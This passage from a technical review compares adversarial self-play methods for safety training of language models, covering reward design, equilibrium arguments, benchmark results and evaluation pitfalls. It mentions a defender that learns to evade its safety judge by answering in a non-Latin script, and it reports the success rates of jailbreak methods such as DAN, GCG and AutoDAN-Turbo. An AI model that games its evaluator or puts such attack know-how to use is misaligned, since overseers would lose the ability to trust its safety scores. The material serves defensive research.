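5. One combined update trains the network on the rewards for both roles.

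The defender gains reward for a harmless answer, for refusing a harmful prompt and for answering a harmless one, and loses reward otherwise. The attacker receives the opposite reward, so it can also win by provoking a refusal of a harmless prompt. The attacker receives a separate reward for preserving the seed's intent, and both roles receive one for following a set format. Both roles reason in private before they write. A Llama 3.1 8B defender answered 93.6% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones with this reasoning, but only 52.8% without it.

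The adversary's state is the defender's own weights θ, so the expected update depends on θ alone and the answer to the first question is yes. The answer to the second is generally no, because one part of the update descends the payoff while the other ascends it. If the two roles used separate weights within the network, the toy game would still rotate. If they shared a single number, with x = y = θ, the defender's part of the update would be −θ and the attacker's +θ. The two would cancel, and θ would never move, however high the worst-case loss |θ| was. Real networks can use the role instructions to separate the two tasks, but the example shows how shared weights can put the players' gradients in conflict.

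Liu and colleagues also prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to every prompt is safe. If some prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could always send it, and the defender would earn a reward of −1. The defender could earn at least zero by refusing everything, so the pair would not be at an equilibrium. They acknowledge that the theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. The guarantee also covers only what the judge counts as safe, and a defender that always refuses would satisfy it.

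### Separate models and swapped rewards

AdvGame followed in December 2025. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker its own weights, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two answers to each. A judge picks the better of each pair, and both models update in the same step to make the winners more likely than the losers.

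On harmful seeds, the defender should deflect the request by offering safe, related information, and on harmless seeds it should comply. The attacker wants the defender to comply on harmful seeds and deflect on harmless ones. A prompt that abandons the seed's meaning always loses to one that keeps it. The game is not zero-sum. If it were, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer.

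The adversary's state consists of the attacker's current weights and a moving average of its past weights, and the attacker with the averaged weights writes the training prompts. The answer to the first question is therefore no, as it is for image attack networks, and the stated objective is a pair of coupled problems rather than φ.

The attacker may matter less than it seems. Paulus and colleagues observe that the attacker only determines how often each prompt appears, so if a defender could choose its answer to each prompt separately, its best policy would not depend on the attacker. But real defenders use the same weights for all prompts, so the frequencies matter because an improvement on one prompt can make another worse. They also matter when the same prompt can come from either a harmful or a benign seed, because the defender sees only the prompt. Deflecting is usually the better answer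 if the prompt comes from a harmful seed 80% of the time, and complying is usually better if that figure is 20%.

AdvGame cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 31.6% to 4.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the results of changing one component at a time, as Paulus and colleagues did. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and DAN contains instructions to play a character without rules.

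| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker that learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge that scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No moving averages | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker helped, but the form of the judge and the moving averages made a bigger difference. The loss of helpfulness varied by model. The share of harmless prompts resembling jailbreaks that Qwen answered fell from 100% to 94.4%, while the share for a Llama 3.1 8B defender fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

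### Alternating phases

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, February 2026) trains an attacker and a defender in turn. It first trains the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, because an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks. The defender then trains for a set number of steps while the attacker is frozen, the attacker trains while the defender is frozen, and the cycle repeats. The rewards for harmful answers and wrong refusals are zero-sum, with a small extra reward for the attacker's format. Half of the seed prompts are harmless.

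The adversary's state is the attacker's weights, so the answer to the first question is no over the whole run. Within one defender phase, the answer is yes, because the attacker is frozen and its prompts do not depend on θ. The defender's objective is then fixed until the next phase, but it is only the loss against that one attacker. Longer phases bring training closer to the alternating full responses that can cycle forever.

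The learning algorithm changes the objective further. MAGIC uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the reward has only two values, and the defender answers a prompt safely with probability p. With large groups, the expected update for that prompt is

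∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

Even against a frozen attacker, GRPO therefore raises the average of 2 arcsin √p rather than the average of p. For the same gain in p, it gives a prompt with p = 0.99 about five times the weight of one with p = 0.5.

Wen and colleagues describe a sequential game in which the attacker chooses a prompt and the defender sees it and answers. At a subgame perfect equilibrium, the defender would give the best answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This order applies to a single exchange. Developers fix a deployed model's weights before attackers write their prompts, so the defender moves first in the larger game.

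*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) presents AdvGRPO, a method from a Microsoft team that trains both the attacker and the defender with GRPO. Training switches between the two every ten steps. A judge, GPT-4.1, scores how far each answer fulfils the harmful request, from 0 to 1. The attacker receives this score, A, plus a score for the quality of its prompt, and the defender receives 1 − A. On harmless prompts, the defender receives a helpfulness score instead. The attacker does not rewrite those prompts, so it has no incentive to provoke needless refusals, unlike the attackers in the other three systems.

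The answers to the three questions are the same as for MAGIC, except that the objective changes every ten steps. Switching after every step gave slightly higher average attack success, but the differences were within the variation between three runs. The attacker's earlier attack training seemed to matter more. Without it, the finished defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak was 32.1% instead of 21.8%, although the results varied widely between runs. If every attack in a group fails, the rewards are about equal and give GRPO almost no training signal, so a defender can easily overpower a weak attacker.

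### Comparison with static training

The table compares each system with its closest static baseline. Self-RedTeam's baseline trains on fixed prompts, AdvGame's uses an attacker that learns only the output format, and MAGIC's uses an attacker that stays frozen after its initial training. The first three result columns show how often WildJailbreak's harmful prompts succeed, and the last three show the share of its harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answers.

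| System | Attacks, before | Attacks, static | Attacks, learned | Answered, before | Answered, static | Answered, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam (14B) | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| AdvGame (7B) | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% | 100.0% | – | 94.4% |
| MAGIC (7B) | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% | 99.2% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| AdvGRPO (7B) | 85.9% | – | 31.7% | 99.2% | – | 95.6% |

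A learned attacker improved safety in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. In MAGIC it improved helpfulness but somewhat reduced safety on this test. Training against the frozen attacker also reduced MAGIC's score for following ordinary instructions from 33.7% to 23.5%, while the full method kept it at 33.2%. With no attacker, the defender was as safe as with the frozen one but answered only 49.6% of the harmless prompts. These results favour learned attackers, but a different penalty for refusals might also have improved the static versions.

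Comparisons between rows are unreliable. Three rows start from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, yet its failure rate before training ranges from 69.6% to 85.9%. Much of this difference probably comes from the judges, since Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o and Wen and colleagues used the classifier Qwen3Guard.

Bullwinkel and colleagues copied their figures for the earlier systems from the AdvGame paper, which makes one of their comparisons misleading. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, they list 95.6% compliance for their defender and 81.2% for AdvGame. But before adversarial training, the model scored 95.6% in their test and 82.4% in the AdvGame test, so both methods left compliance almost unchanged.

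### What else can move the target

A judge that stays the same throughout training gives a fixed payoff, but that payoff may be wrong. The defender can learn to write harmful answers that the judge misses, and the attacker can learn to provoke safe answers that it flags. To stop the defender from evading the judge, Bullwinkel and colleagues had to set its reward to zero when it answered English requests largely in a non-Latin script. In AdvGame, scoring answers one at a time appeared to give higher rewards during validation, but the resulting defender was less safe on the benchmarks. Liu and colleagues tested for overfitting to the judge by training with Qwen3Guard and evaluating with WildGuard. Eight of eleven safety measures improved compared with using WildGuard for both, which is good evidence against overfitting to one judge, though not against errors that both judges share.

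Judge errors matter more as the defender improves. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge flags all of them but also 2% of safe answers. The measured success rate is then about 3%, and two thirds of the flagged successes are false. Sheshadri and colleagues checked by hand and found that most of the successes their automatic judge flagged in some tests may have been false.

All four systems also penalize models for drifting from a reference model. If the reference stays fixed, this adds a fixed term to the objective, but it moves the optimum. With penalty weight β, the best defender gives each answer a probability proportional to

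p_ref × exp(R/β),

where p_ref is the answer's probability under the reference model and R is its reward. Suppose there are two possible answers, the safe one has a reward 1 higher than the harmful one, and the reference gives the harmful one 99% of the time. With β = 0.1, the weight AdvGame uses, the best defender still gives the harmful answer about 0.4% of the time. The equilibrium theorems assume no such penalty, so they do not rule this out. Updating the reference during training would change the objective again.

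Adding seeds or changing the mix of harmful and harmless ones changes the training objective, but random sampling from a fixed set does not, because the expected update averages over the samples. Even with a fixed seed set, the prompts the defender receives change in a similar way when the attacker changes how it rewrites the seeds.

### Testing with a newly trained attacker

The attack success rate during training measures f(θ, w) for the current attacker, so it can fall because the defender has improved or because the attacker has stopped finding new weaknesses. Liu and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a defender on fixed prompts. It quickly became almost perfectly harmless in training but did worse than the self-play defender on new benchmarks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a narrow set of framings, which may explain why the defender still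 failed on 25.7% of DAN prompts.

A better test is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it, as Hamm and Mehra did with image classifiers. The new attacker can find weaknesses that the original one missed. In separate attacker experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, training raised a Qwen3.5-9B attacker's success rate on HarmBench requests from 0.5% to 71.0% against a fixed GPT-4.1.

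The main defender tests for the four systems used fixed prompts or ready-made attack methods. Some of these methods succeeded more often than the training attacker, and others less often. With ten attempts per request, AdvGame's own attacker succeeded against its Qwen defender on 11.3% of HarmBench requests. PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts, succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0%. GCG succeeded on 25.3%, but it writes unreadable suffixes, which AdvGame does not try to defend against. Wen and colleagues paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training, found that the results levelled off, and interpreted this as an equilibrium. However, AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated jailbreak method, succeeded against the finished defender on 54.69% of requests, down from 75.00% before training.

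A single new attacker can also get stuck on one tactic. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. Several attackers with different starting points give a better estimate of the worst case. The defenders trained in the four systems' experiments had 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the results do not show how well the methods work on much larger models.
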